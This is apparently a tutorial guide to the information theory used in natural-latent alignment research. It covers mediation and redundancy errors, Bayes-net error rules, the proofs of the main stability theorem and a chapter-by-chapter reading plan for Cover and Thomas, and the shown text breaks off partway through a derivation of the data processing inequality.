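# Learning information-theoretic error analysis for natural-latent research: textbooks, chapters and order of study

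## Natural latents and the errors their theorems track

Natural abstraction is a research programme in AI alignment theory about when two minds that predict the same world must also share concepts, so that a human idea such as "tree" or "temperature" has a counterpart inside a machine that learned about the world in its own way. The programme's main formal object is the natural latent. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that a modeller includes to explain the observed variables, as a doctor uses a disease to explain symptoms. A natural latent is a latent that meets two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Real systems almost never meet them exactly, so the theorems about natural latents include error terms measured in bits, and much of the work of proving or checking such a theorem is bounding how those errors add up.

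### The translation question

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, pose the problem with two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. Their models agree on the distribution of two observables, X1 and X2, such as the states of two separate regions of space, but may explain them with completely different latent variables. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous the worry that two theories can make all the same predictions and have no internal structure in common. There is some everyday evidence of convergence, however. Babies pick up a word from a handful of examples, and engineers can often merge separately trained neural networks.

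Alice's and Bob's latents must each account for all the dependence between X1 and X2. What other condition must Alice's latent satisfy to guarantee that it is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses?

Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in every case only if it is a function of X1 alone and also a function of X2 alone. This is because Bob could use X1 as his latent, and he could equally use X2. X1 is allowed because once Bob knows it, X2 can tell him nothing more about it, so the two are independent given X1. The condition is also sufficient, which follows from a theorem that a mediating latent determines any redundant one. Wentworth and Lorell required only that one agent's latent be "faithfully expressed" in terms of the other's in their March 2025 draft, but they required a function in the September version.

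"Is a function of" is too strict for real data, though, so the useful version of the result uses "has low entropy given" instead.

### The information quantities, with two coins

Let X be a fair coin flip, and let Y be a copy of X that is wrong with probability 1/10. Logarithms are base 2, so information is measured in bits.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

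A fair coin has 1 bit. Y is also fair when taken by itself, so H(Y) = 1 too. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty in Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x,y) log p(y|x)

For the copied coin, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits. The chain rule for entropy, H(X,Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), gives 1 + 0.469 = 1.469 bits for the pair, compared with 2 bits for two independent fair coins.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

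D(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)]

It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree. It is not symmetric. If P is a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, D(P||Q) is 0.737 bits and D(Q||P) is 0.531. It is infinite when Q rules out an outcome that P allows. Its chain rule splits a comparison of pairs into a comparison of the first variables and an average comparison of the second given the first, where the average E runs over P:

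D(P[X,Y]||Q[X,Y]) = D(P[X]||Q[X]) + E D(P[Y|X]||Q[Y|X])

If P is the copied pair and Q is a pair of independent fair coins, the first term is zero because X is fair under both, and the second is 0.531 bits.

That last number is also the mutual information between X and Y, which is the KL divergence of the true pair from the pair that the same two coins would form if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = D(P[X,Y]||P[X]P[Y]) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

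Conditional mutual information is the same quantity computed separately for each value of a third variable Z and then averaged:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X,Z)

Conditioning can increase or decrease mutual information. If X and Y are independent fair coin tosses and Z records whether they match, X and Y have zero mutual information, but given Z each determines the other, so I(X;Y|Z) is 1 bit. Mutual information also has a chain rule, I(X,Y;Z) = I(X;Z) + I(Y;Z|X). In this example, the first term on the right is 0 because one coin alone gives no information about whether they match, and the second is 1 bit because the other coin then determines Z.

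### Factorization and diagram error

A Bayes net is a graph with one node per variable and arrows that never form a loop. A node's parents are the variables whose arrows point into it. A distribution factors over the net when it equals the product of each variable's distribution given its parents. People mostly use such graphs to build a distribution. In *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, Wentworth and Lorell instead take the distribution as given and treat the graph as a claim, which may be true or false, that the distribution factors over it.

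A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables places no constraint on their distribution, because the chain rule of probability guarantees its factorization. Each missing arrow represents an independence assumption. A factorization still holds after arrows are added, so fully independent variables satisfy every graph over them. The arrows also do not have to follow causes. If each step's faults on an assembly line depend only on the step before, the factorization still holds when the chain runs backwards from the third step to the first.

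The diagram error of a graph is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the graph's factorization:

ε = D(P[Y1,…,Yn] || Π P[Yj | parents of Yj])

The right-hand side uses P's own conditional distributions. No other distribution that factors over the graph is closer to P in this direction of the divergence.

If the variables are listed with parents before children, the chain rule for KL divergence splits the error into a sum with one term per variable. The term for Yj is the conditional mutual information between Yj and the earlier variables that are not its parents, given its parents. A three-variable graph with one arrow missing has only one term that can be nonzero. This is why the errors in the three conditions below, which are drawn as graphs, are familiar information quantities.

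### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ mediates between X1 and X2 when the two are independent given Λ. In graph form, Λ has an arrow to each observable and the observables have none between them. The error is

D(P[X1,X2,Λ] || P[Λ]P[X1|Λ]P[X2|Λ])
= E log ( P[X1,X2|Λ] / (P[X1|Λ]P[X2|Λ]) )
= I(X1;X2|Λ)

The factor P[Λ] appears on both sides and cancels, and what is left is the definition of conditional mutual information.

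Redundancy is the demand that each observable alone carry the latent's information about the observables. It comes in two strengths. The weaker, stochastic form uses the chain X2→X1→Λ, in which X2 has nothing to add about Λ once X1 is known. Here P[X2]P[X1|X2] cancels:

D(P[X1,X2,Λ] || P[X2]P[X1|X2]P[Λ|X1])
= E log ( P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1] )
= I(X2;Λ|X1)

Swapping the observables gives I(X1;Λ|X2). A latent Λ is a *stochastic natural latent* with error ε if I(X1;X2|Λ), I(X2;Λ|X1) and I(X1;Λ|X2) are each at most ε. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* uses this mutual-information form throughout, and newcomers may find it easier than the graphs.

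The stronger form requires each observable to determine the latent's value, at least approximately. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* expresses this condition as a graph in which X has arrows to two copies of Y. The copies always agree, so they can be independent given X only if X determines Y. In the KL divergence, the true distribution contributes P[X]P[Y|X] and the factorization contributes P[X]P[Y|X]P[Y|X]. Cancelling leaves one factor of P[Y|X] in the denominator, so the divergence is the expected value of −log P[Y|X], which is H(Y|X). A *deterministic natural latent* with error ε therefore has I(X1;X2|Λ), H(Λ|X1) and H(Λ|X2) each at most ε.

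Low conditional entropy is a statement about an average, and the same post leaves open whether it implies that some function of X equals Y with high probability. It does, because guessing the most probable value of Y given X is right with probability at least 2^(−H(Y|X)). Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias that is flipped 1,000 times, then 1,000 times more. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first, so by this bound someone who has seen only the second batch can name that median correctly at least 96% of the time.

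The stochastic and deterministic redundancy errors can differ substantially. If Λ is a hidden fair coin, and X1 and X2 are copies of it that are each independently wrong 10% of the time, then mediation holds exactly, each stochastic redundancy error is 0.211 bits, and each deterministic one is 0.469 bits. A constant latent, which carries no information, has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.320 bits. Under the deterministic form, it therefore scores better than the coin that generated the data. A commenter under *$500 Bounty Problem* (2025) used this family as a test case and put the crossover, above which the constant scores better, at a copying error of about 8%.

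The deterministic conditions always imply the stochastic ones, because I(X2;Λ|X1) equals H(Λ|X1) minus H(Λ|X1,X2) and so cannot exceed H(Λ|X1). The reverse fails for a given latent. Attach ten unrelated coin flips to Λ and all three conditional mutual informations stay where they were, while H(Λ|X1) goes up by ten bits. (Whether *some* good deterministic latent exists whenever a stochastic one does is a harder matter, which Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, settled up to a constant factor.)

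A commenter on the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (∃ means "there exists") gives a more everyday example. Room temperature affects whether your mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. Suppose these are independent given the temperature, and that once you have looked at the mirror, checking your skin adds almost no information about the temperature. Then temperature is an approximate stochastic natural latent, even though you could not determine it to the nearest degree from the mirror. A reply pointed out that the example works only if fog and goose pimples start at about the same temperature.

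### Why the theorems are about errors: a gas

The standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as X1 and X2. Given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are very nearly independent. Either chunk alone yields a good estimate of the temperature. Both properties are only approximate, even though this is about as favourable a case as physics offers.

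An exact deterministic natural latent needs two functions with f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1. The joint distribution then has to split into blocks, where each state of either chunk belongs to a single block and the chunks are independent within each block. *$500 Bounty Problem* notes that an exact stochastic natural latent requires the same blocks. But in the usual model of a gas, any energy has some probability, however small, at any temperature. Every state of the first chunk can therefore occur with every state of the second, so there is only one block, and f1 and f2 must be constant. A constant mediates between the chunks only if they are independent, and they are not, since a hot chunk predicts a hot neighbour. So no exact natural latent exists here, and the same argument rules one out for any pair of dependent observables in which every combination is possible.

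Suppose each chunk holds a trillion atoms, which at room conditions fill a cube about a thirtieth of a millimetre across. The energy of one chunk determines the temperature to roughly one part in a million, or 0.00025 kelvin. If Alice and Bob initially know the temperature only to within a 100-kelvin range, the chunks share about 16 bits of information. With the temperature itself as the latent, the mediation error is negligible. The redundancy error is half a bit, because a second chunk of equal size halves the variance of the temperature estimate, which adds half a bit of information about it. Making both chunks bigger increases the shared information but leaves the redundancy error at half a bit.

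The deterministic form does worse, since temperature as a real number has infinitely many digits and no chunk determines them all, so one has to round it. Rounding to a hundredth of a kelvin brings H(Λ|X1) down to about 0.06 bits, but the chunks still carry information about differences within each hundredth. The mediation error, which is the information they share given the rounded temperature, is now nearly three bits. The discussion under the bounty post describes the same trade-off for 32 coins whose five-digit binary labels give their biases, where dropping the low-order digits improves redundancy but worsens mediation.

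The constants in these proofs matter in practice. If an error of half a bit doubles, Alice loses one bit of the 16. A proof that let the same error grow thirtyfold would allow an error of fifteen bits, nearly everything the chunks have in common. Its conclusion would guarantee almost nothing here, even though the bound still went to zero with ε.

Three books teach most of the mathematics for controlling such errors. *Elements of Information Theory*, by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas, is the standard first textbook on entropy, KL divergence and mutual information. *Information Theory: From Coding to Learning*, by Yury Polyanskiy and Yihong Wu, is a newer graduate text that covers KL divergence alongside other measures of how distributions differ, and it spends much more time on statistics than Cover and Thomas do. Lucien Le Cam's *Asymptotic Methods in Statistical Decision Theory* (1986) is a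 research monograph on when one source of data can substitute for another, and is by far the hardest of the three.

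## What a natural-latent proof asks of its reader

Which chapters of these books matter depends on which facts the proofs use. The main theorem in the September 2025 paper by Wentworth and Lorell is short enough to take apart completely. Suppose a latent Λ mediates between the observables with error at most εmed. Suppose also that each observable determines a second latent Λ' with error at most εred, so that H(Λ'|X1) and H(Λ'|X2) are both at most εred. Then

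H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ εmed + 2εred

Intuitively, Λ is like a pipe between X1 and X2. Anything someone could learn from X1 alone and also from X2 alone must have passed through the pipe, so anyone who knows what is in the pipe knows it too.

In the translation problem, Λ' is Alice's latent and Λ is Bob's, so the bound contains only Alice's redundancy error and Bob's mediation error. For the gas, Alice's rounded temperature had a redundancy error of about 0.06 bits, so if Bob's latent mediates almost exactly, he lacks at most about 0.12 bits of her rounded temperature. Her mediation error of nearly three bits matters only when she tries to work out a redundant latent of Bob's from her own.

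The theorem has a proof by graphs and a proof by entropies. They need overlapping but different skills.

### Four rules for working with graphs

In a graphical proof, each step starts from graphs that hold to within known errors and produces a new graph with a bound on its error. This method saves a lot of work. One commenter under *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* re-proved an early natural-latent theorem from memory, using the older axioms for independence instead. The proof took two or three days and gave weaker error bounds.

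The **Frankenstein rule** applies to two graphs, G and H, over the same variables, when one ordering of the variables puts parents before children in both. We can then build a third graph by taking each variable's incoming arrows from either G or H. The new graph's error is at most the sum of the errors of G and H.

For the proof, we number the variables in the shared order. We write Bi for all the variables before Xi, Gi and Hi for the parents of Xi in the two graphs, and Ci for the parents chosen for Xi in the new graph. As before, E is an average under P.

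D(P || Π P[Xi|Ci])

= Σ E D(P[Xi|Bi] || P[Xi|Ci])

≤ Σ E D(P[Xi|Bi] || P[Xi|Gi]) + Σ E D(P[Xi|Bi] || P[Xi|Hi])

= D(P || Π P[Xi|Gi]) + D(P || Π P[Xi|Hi])

≤ εG + εH

The first equality is the chain rule for KL divergence. It works because Ci lies inside Bi, so each factor on the right is a distribution for Xi given the variables before it. The inequality comes from adding a second divergence for each variable, which cannot be negative. The next line applies the chain rule in reverse, once for each graph, and the last line uses the assumption about the two errors.

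The added terms only loosen the bound, so anyone who knows the error for each variable can get a better bound by stopping at the second line. For example, if a third coin records whether the two fair coins from before match, each of the three has one bit of mutual information with the other two together. A graph that cuts off one coin and joins the other two therefore has an error of one bit. Combining the three such graphs gives a graph with no arrows, and the simple rule bounds its error by three bits. The terms in the second line are zero for the first coin, zero for the second and one bit for the third, and their sum of one bit is the exact error.

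The expectation E in these lines is easy to leave out. An early copy of *Some Rules* omitted it from the variable-by-variable version, and a reader pointed out that without the E, the expression depended on the values of the earlier variables and so was not a single number.

Both conditions of the rule matter. Every distribution over two variables satisfies both X→Y and Y→X with no error. Taking X's incoming arrows from the first graph and Y's from the second would leave neither variable with a parent, so the rule would wrongly imply that any two variables are independent. For the coin and its 10%-wrong copy, the true error of the graph with no arrows is 0.531 bits. The rule doesn't allow this step because no single ordering of the variables suits both starting graphs.

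Another commenter first thought the rule needed an extra condition, then realised that the graphs in the attempted proof had different variables. Adding each missing variable to the graph that lacks it, with an arrow from every other variable, fixes this. This step is always valid because it adds no independence assumption.

**Factorization transfer** is the result that if a simple model Q factors exactly over a graph and D(P||Q) ≤ ε, then P factors over the same graph to within ε.

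D(P||Q)

= Σ E D(P[Xi|Bi] || Q[Xi|Gi])

≥ Σ ( E D(P[Xi|Bi] || Q[Xi|Gi]) − E D(P[Xi|Gi] || Q[Xi|Gi]) )

= Σ E D(P[Xi|Bi] || P[Xi|Gi])

= D(P || Π P[Xi|Gi])

The first equality uses the chain rule and the assumption that Q factors over the graph, which allows Gi to replace Bi in Q's conditional distributions. The inequality subtracts KL divergences, which cannot be negative. The next line writes both divergences as expected log-ratios, where log Q[Xi|Gi] cancels only because both expectations are taken over P. The last line applies the chain rule in reverse.

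This is why P's own conditional distributions give the closest fit to P that a graph allows, as assumed in the definition of diagram error. Suppose P is the fair coin and its copy, and Q is two independent coins that each land heads 90% of the time. D(P||Q) is 2.005 bits. The graph with no arrow has an error of 0.531 bits. The subtracted terms make up the other 1.474 bits, 0.737 for each coin, because Q has both biases wrong.

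The **bookkeeping rule** is that if every distribution that factors over graph G also factors over graph H, then for any distribution P, H's error is no larger than G's. To prove it, let Q be P's factorization over G, so that G's error is D(P||Q). Q factors over G by construction and so over H by assumption. By factorization transfer, H's error is therefore at most D(P||Q). The rule covers routine moves such as adding an arrow or merging two nodes into one.

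It replaced a list of separate rules in the original post, one of which was false. That rule allowed any reordering within a group of fully connected variables, as long as no loop appeared. It fails for the chain A→B→C when all three variables are copies of one fair coin. B and C form a fully connected pair, and reversing the arrow between them gives A→B←C. In this new graph, A and C have no arrow between them and no common parent, so they must be independent. The chain has no error, but the new graph has an error of one bit. The reordering is safe when no arrows enter the group from outside, and the post used the rule in a proof that needed only this safe case.

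**The dangly bit lemma.** Suppose X determines Y to within ε, meaning that H(Y|X) ≤ ε, and some graph that includes X holds to within ε'. Then one can hang a copy of Y from X, with X as its only parent, and the larger graph holds to within ε + ε'. If Q[X,Z] is the old graph's factorization, with Z for all the other variables, then

D(P[X,Y,Z] || Q[X,Z]P[Y|X])

= D(P[X,Z] || Q[X,Z]) + I(Y;Z|X)

≤ ε' + H(Y|X)

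The equality follows from the chain rule again and the definition of conditional mutual information. The inequality holds because nothing can carry more information about Y than the uncertainty that remains in Y. The argument still works when Z already contains another copy of Y.

### The theorem by graphs

The September paper gives the proof of its main theorem as a series of pictures. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* has the same argument in one sentence: use the dangly bit lemma twice, then marginalize out X1 and X2. (To marginalize out a variable is to sum over its values so that it disappears from the distribution.)

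The starting graph has arrows from Λ to X1 and from Λ to X2, and its error is at most εmed. Hang one copy of Λ' from X1, at a cost of at most εred, and another copy from X2, at the same cost. The result is

Λ' ← X1 ← Λ → X2 → Λ'

with an error of at most εmed + 2εred. Removing X1 and X2 leaves Λ' ← Λ → Λ'. As with any such two-copy graph, its error is a conditional entropy, here H(Λ'|Λ), the quantity to bound.

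The last step relies on two unstated facts. The first is that dropping variables from two distributions cannot increase the KL divergence between them, which is a case of the data processing inequality. But the simplified distribution that remains may differ from P's own factorization over the graph. Its route from Λ to Λ' runs through X1 or X2, and the probabilities along that route need not equal P[Λ'|Λ], because in P, Λ may carry information about Λ' that X1 does not. The second fact is factorization transfer. Because the simplified distribution factors over the graph, P's own factorization is at least as close to P in KL divergence.

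This proof doesn't use the Frankenstein rule. Wentworth and Lorell needed it for an older theorem about many observables, along with a "stitching" rule for joining graphs that share some variables, which they dropped from the September version.

### The theorem by entropies

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, a post written as a comment on the September paper, proves the same theorem in three lines. The heart of it is an inequality that holds for any discrete variables A, B, C and F:

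H(F|C) ≤ H(F|A,C) + H(F|B,C) + I(A;B|C)

The first step splits the uncertainty in F into the part that A removes and the part that it leaves. This is the definition of conditional mutual information, rearranged:

H(F|C) = H(F|A,C) + I(A;F|C)

The second step puts B next to F. A pair of variables carries at least as much information about A as one of them does, and the chain rule for mutual information then splits the pair:

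I(A;F|C) ≤ I(A;B,F|C) = I(A;B|C) + I(A;F|B,C)

The third step bounds what is left over by an entropy:

I(A;F|B,C) = H(F|B,C) − H(F|A,B,C) ≤ H(F|B,C)

Substituting the third line into the second, and the second into the first, gives the inequality.

The third step requires F to be discrete, which guarantees that H(F|A,B,C) is not negative. The entropy formula for continuous variables can give negative values, so the step may fail if F is, for example, an unrounded temperature.

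The theorem follows by setting F = Λ', C = Λ, A = X1 and B = X2:

H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1,Λ) + H(Λ'|X2,Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

≤ H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

≤ 2εred + εmed

The middle line drops the conditioning on Λ from the first two terms, which cannot make them smaller because conditioning never increases entropy on average. Λ has to stay in the third term because conditioning can increase or decrease mutual information.

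Neither constant in the bound can be lowered. Let X1 and X2 be independent coins, let Λ' be the pair of them, and let Λ be a constant. The mediation error is zero, the entropy of Λ' given either coin is the entropy of the other, and H(Λ'|Λ) is the sum of the two entropies, so the factor of 2 is necessary. It remains necessary for arbitrarily small errors, because the coins can be heavily biased. If instead X1, X2 and Λ' are all copies of one coin, with Λ still constant, the redundancy errors are zero and H(Λ'|Λ) equals the mediation error.

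The entropy proof is easier to check than the graphical proof, and it shows where each part of the slack comes from. The graphical proof is better when an argument involves many variables with different parents. *Stability* adds that the entropy derivations also work, almost unchanged, for individual strings in place of random variables, with Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a string) in place of entropy.

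### Two batches of a thousand flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with the coin of unknown bias and its two batches of 1,000 flips. Every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. X1 and X2 are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ' is the median of the first batch, which is the side that came up more often.

The flips are independent once the bias is known, so εmed = 0. Each possible number of heads in the second batch gives a probability that the first batch had a majority of heads, and that probability has an entropy. Every count from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so H(Λ'|X2) is the unweighted average of these 1,001 entropies, which is 0.058 bits.

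A rough estimate is consistent with this. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range is 0.06 wide, and the uncertainty is about one bit inside it and almost zero outside, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

The printed formula for the chance of N1 heads in the first batch given N2 in the second is worth checking by hand, because three of its gamma functions (which extend the factorial) are on the wrong side of the fraction bar. For batches of two flips, it gives 0.1 as the chance of one head in the first batch given one in the second, but the correct value is 0.4. The paper's script has the correct formula and includes a check that the probabilities add up to one, so the 0.058 is sound.

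With εred = 0.058, the theorem gives H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, and this is the figure in the paper. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to halve it. The symbol εred stands for the larger of two redundancy errors, and here they are very unequal. Λ' is the median of the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly and H(Λ'|X1) = 0. Only the second batch contributes:

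H(Λ'|Λ) ≤ H(Λ'|X1) + H(Λ'|X2) + I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0 + 0.058 + 0

In the exercise, the bias should mediate between the flips and the median to within 0.058 bits. The mediation error is I(X1,X2;Λ'|Λ), which equals H(Λ'|Λ) here because the flips determine the median.

The theorem as stated gives a bound of 0.12 bits on H(Λ'|Λ), the same proof with separate errors gives 0.058, and direct calculation gives the true value, about 0.041. The gap between the last two figures comes entirely from the step that drops Λ. Someone who knows the exact bias can predict the first batch's median better than someone who can only estimate it from a second batch, and the bound does not reflect this difference.

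### Many observables

The theorem covers any number of observables, but the proof uses only two of them, and its bound doesn't depend on how many there are. The September paper nevertheless warns that the bound scales with the number of observables, using the example of a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. The warning and the example come from the March draft, where Wentworth and Lorell's definition of redundancy required only that dropping any single observable preserve the information about the latent. Any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000. The September definition would require every single roll to determine the latent by itself, which no roll comes close to doing.

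Grouping observables into batches fixes this. In the coin example, if Λ' records whether the coin's bias is above one half, it holds one bit of information. A single flip leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about Λ', so with two single flips as the observables the bound is 1.62 bits, which is useless for a one-bit variable. A batch of 1,000 flips leaves about 0.041 bits, so with two batches the bound falls to 0.08 bits.

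Grouping also helps with mediation. For n observables, the mediation error is

Σ H(Xi|Λ) − H(X1,…,Xn|Λ)

This sum measures all the dependence among the observables that remains given Λ. If the observables form two groups, it splits into the remaining dependence within the first group, the remaining dependence within the second, and the mutual information between the groups given Λ. All three terms are non-negative, and only the last contributes if each group is treated as a single observable.

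The mediation error can depend heavily on how the variables are grouped. Suppose an instrument takes 1,000 readings and, given Λ, each reading depends on the earlier ones only through the reading just before it, with which it shares 0.01 bits. If each reading is a separate variable, the mediation error is 999 × 0.01, or about 10 bits. If the first 500 readings form one variable and the last 500 another, the error is 0.01 bits, because the second half depends on the first only through reading 500.

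In the older theorem, the growth with n is built into the proof. Its conclusion bounds I(X;Λ'|Λ), where X stands for all the observables together. The chain rule splits this into one term per observable, and each term is at most

I(Xj;others|Λ) + I(Xj;Λ'|others) + I(Λ;Λ'|X)

where "others" means every observable except Xj. The first part is a mediation error and the second a redundancy error. Summing over j gives n copies of each. In the graphical version, the n copies come from n graphs, one for each observable, which the Frankenstein rule combines.

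The third part was the older theorem's extra assumption that the two latents are related only through the observables. Without it, Λ could contain a random bit R, and Λ' could record whether R matches some bit of X1. Λ' alone would then look like pure noise and pass the old redundancy test, but together with Λ it would reveal that bit of X1. The September theorem doesn't need this assumption because I(Λ;Λ'|X) cannot exceed H(Λ'|X), which is already at most εred.

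In the post that introduced the older theorem, Wentworth and Lorell call its general bound "somewhat unimpressive". They suggest requiring the latent to be redundant across two halves of the system, so that the two-observable bound applies. They repeat this advice for the die in both versions of the paper and expect it to give much better bounds.

Whether grouping improves the bound depends on how fast the individual errors shrink as n grows. With 1,000 flips of the coin and its bias as the latent, each flip adds only about 0.0007 bits of information about the bias given the other 999, so the thousand redundancy errors add up to 0.72 bits. If the flips are split into halves, each half adds 0.5 bits to what the other half reveals about the bias, for a total of 1 bit, so grouping makes the bound slightly worse in this case.

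If the latent is instead the exact number of heads, anyone who knows it and 999 of the flips can deduce the last one, so each redundancy error is about 0.72 bits and the thousand errors add up to over 700 bits. Grouping the flips into two halves reduces the total to about 11 bits, which is still useless because the number of heads contains only 10 bits. But grouping helps in cases like this, where the single errors stay the same size however many observables there are. Wentworth and Lorell use the same problem in the die example to warn that the low-order digits of a latent can ruin it.

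### A self-test

Each row of the table lists a step from the proofs above, the skill it requires, and an exercise. Someone who can do all the exercises without looking back can follow either proof of the theorem.

| Proof step | Skill it needs | Exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a graph's error into one term per variable | Chain rule for KL divergence | Write out the first line of the Frankenstein proof and find where it fails if a child comes before its parent |
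| Adding or subtracting divergences | Non-negativity, and keeping track of which way the inequality points | Explain why the Frankenstein proof adds terms and the transfer proof subtracts them |
| Cancelling Q in factorization transfer | Writing divergences as expected log-ratios | Find the step that breaks if the assumption bounds D(Q‖P) instead of D(P‖Q) |
| Replacing one graph by another | Reading independences off a Bayes net | Show that A→B→C and A→B←C make different assumptions about A and C |
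| Marginalizing out X1 and X2 | Data processing inequality | Prove from the chain rule that dropping a variable cannot increase KL divergence |
| Splitting H(F given C) | Converting between entropy and conditional mutual information | Write I(A;F given B,C) as a difference of entropies in two ways |
| Putting B next to F | Chain rule for mutual information | Find the exact quantity that this step throws away |
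| Forgetting Λ in the redundancy terms | Knowing that conditioning lowers entropy on average but may raise mutual information | Build three coins for which conditioning raises mutual information from 0 to 1 bit |
| Getting from 0.12 to 0.058 bits | Keeping separate errors separate | Redo the coin example with the median of the second batch as Λ' |
| Grouping observables | Splitting a sum of entropies into parts within and between groups | Do the split for four observables in two pairs, and say which part survives |

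## Cover and Thomas: what to read, what to skip

Chapter 2 of *Elements of Information Theory* (Cover and Thomas, 2006) covers most of the skills in the self-test, including the chain rules, non-negativity, the data processing inequality and the conversions between entropy and mutual information. The chapter is 28 pages long, in a book of nearly 700. The main skill it leaves out is reading independences off a Bayes net, which has no section anywhere in the book.

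The rest of the book is mostly about compressing data and sending it through noisy channels. A reader who wants to follow natural-latent proofs can leave nearly all of that for later and start with about 65 pages. One good probability course is enough preparation. The Santa Fe Institute's online course *Introduction to Information Theory* calls the book fairly accessible, which seems right for those 65 pages.

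Cover and Thomas call KL divergence "relative entropy". They often write a proof as a long chain of inequalities and give the reasons only afterwards. They intended these chains as pop quizzes. Covering up the reasons and supplying them yourself is good practice for natural-latent proofs, which look much the same.

### Which chapters

The chapter, section and page numbers here are those of the second edition.

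| Chapter | What to read | Pages | Use in natural-latent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Entropy, Relative Entropy, and Mutual Information | All of it (2.1–2.10) | 13–41 | Nearly every step of the proofs |
| 4. Entropy Rates of a Stochastic Process | 4.4 | 81–84 | Data processing for KL divergence |
| 8. Differential Entropy | 8.1, 8.3–8.6 | 243–245, 247–256 | Continuous latents such as temperature |
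| 11. Information Theory and Statistics | First half of 11.6; 11.7–11.8 | 366–371, 375–384 | What a KL error means for someone with data |
| 12. Maximum Entropy | 12.1–12.2 | 409–413 | Early work on abstraction |
| 17. Inequalities in Information Theory | 17.1, 17.3 | 657–660, 663–665 | Reference |
| 14. Kolmogorov Complexity | 14.1–14.3, later | 464–475 | Versions of the theorems for individual strings |
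| 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 13, 15, 16 | Skip at first | | Coding, channels, gambling and the stock market |

Chapter 8 explains why the entropy proof of the main theorem needs a discrete latent. It also shows that, for continuous variables, entropy can be negative but KL divergence and mutual information cannot. Section 8.3 relates the entropy of a continuous variable to the entropy of its rounded version. Once the bins are small, halving their width adds about one bit of entropy. This is the calculation behind the rounded temperature of the gas.

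Cover and Thomas (2006) give KL divergence a practical meaning in Chapter 11, *Information Theory and Statistics*. If data come from P1, the log-likelihood ratio between P1 and a rival P2 grows by about D(P1||P2) bits per sample. A diagram error is therefore the rate at which evidence accumulates against a graph with a missing arrow. For the fair coin and its 10%-wrong copy, the graph with no arrow has an error of 0.531 bits. After 20 pairs of flips, the evidence against that graph is typically about 10.6 bits, or odds of more than 1,500 to one.

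Section 11.6 contains a result that is easy to misapply. Let E be a closed convex set of distributions, Q a distribution outside it, and P\* the member of E with the smallest D(P\*||Q). Then every P in E satisfies

D(P||Q) ≥ D(P||P\*) + D(P\*||Q)

Cover and Thomas call this a "Pythagorean" theorem because squared distances behave the same way around an obtuse angle. It cannot replace the proof of factorization transfer, although both split a divergence by way of a closest distribution. The closest distribution is in the first position of D in the theorem, and in the second in factorization transfer. The theorem also requires a convex set, and the distributions that factor over a graph need not form one. For example, take two independent coins that each land heads 90% of the time, and two that each land heads 10% of the time. An equal mixture of these two distributions is the pair of noisy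 copies of a hidden coin from earlier, which share 0.320 bits and so are not independent.

The rest of 11.6 can wait. It depends on the method of types, a way of counting sequences that have the same proportions of each symbol.

Chapter 12 shows that, among distributions with given averages, the one with the most entropy has an exponential form. For a die whose average roll is 4, the probabilities rise by a constant factor from each face to the next, from 0.103 for a one to 0.247 for a six. Early work on natural abstraction, before natural latents, used distributions of this form to describe the dependence between distant parts of a system. Someone who reads only the recent papers can skip this chapter.

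The University of Oxford's information theory course sets chapters 1–8 and 11 of the 1991 edition of Cover and Thomas, where chapter 7 covers Kolmogorov complexity, chapter 8 covers channel capacity and chapter 11 covers maximum entropy. The same material is in chapters 1–7, 12 and 14 of the 2006 edition. A student who uses Oxford's chapter numbers with the 2006 edition will miss Kolmogorov complexity and maximum entropy but will read about differential entropy and statistics, which suit natural latents better.

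University of Oxford's *B8.4 Information Theory (2025-26)* (2025) describes 16 lectures, largely about how far one can compress a message and how much a noisy channel can carry. Chapters 3, 5 and 7 of Cover and Thomas cover those topics, but the proofs in the previous section use none of these chapters. Cover and Thomas's list of "essential vitamins" is chapters 2–5, 7–11 and 15, which includes the hundred pages on communication networks but leaves out the chapters on maximum entropy and inequalities. Both the course and the list are sensible for someone who wants to learn information theory as a subject, but they are a slow way to reach the data processing inequality, which is on page 34.

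### The data processing inequality

If an experiment measures the state of a system, further processing of the measurement cannot leave us less uncertain about the state than the raw measurement did. Lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) use this as an example.

Let X be the state, Y the measurement and Z the result of the processing. Z depends on X only through Y, so I(X;Z|Y) = 0. Variables related in this way form a *Markov chain*, written X→Y→Z. The chain rule for mutual information splits I(X;Y,Z) in either order:

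I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y)

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

The last term of the first line is zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z)

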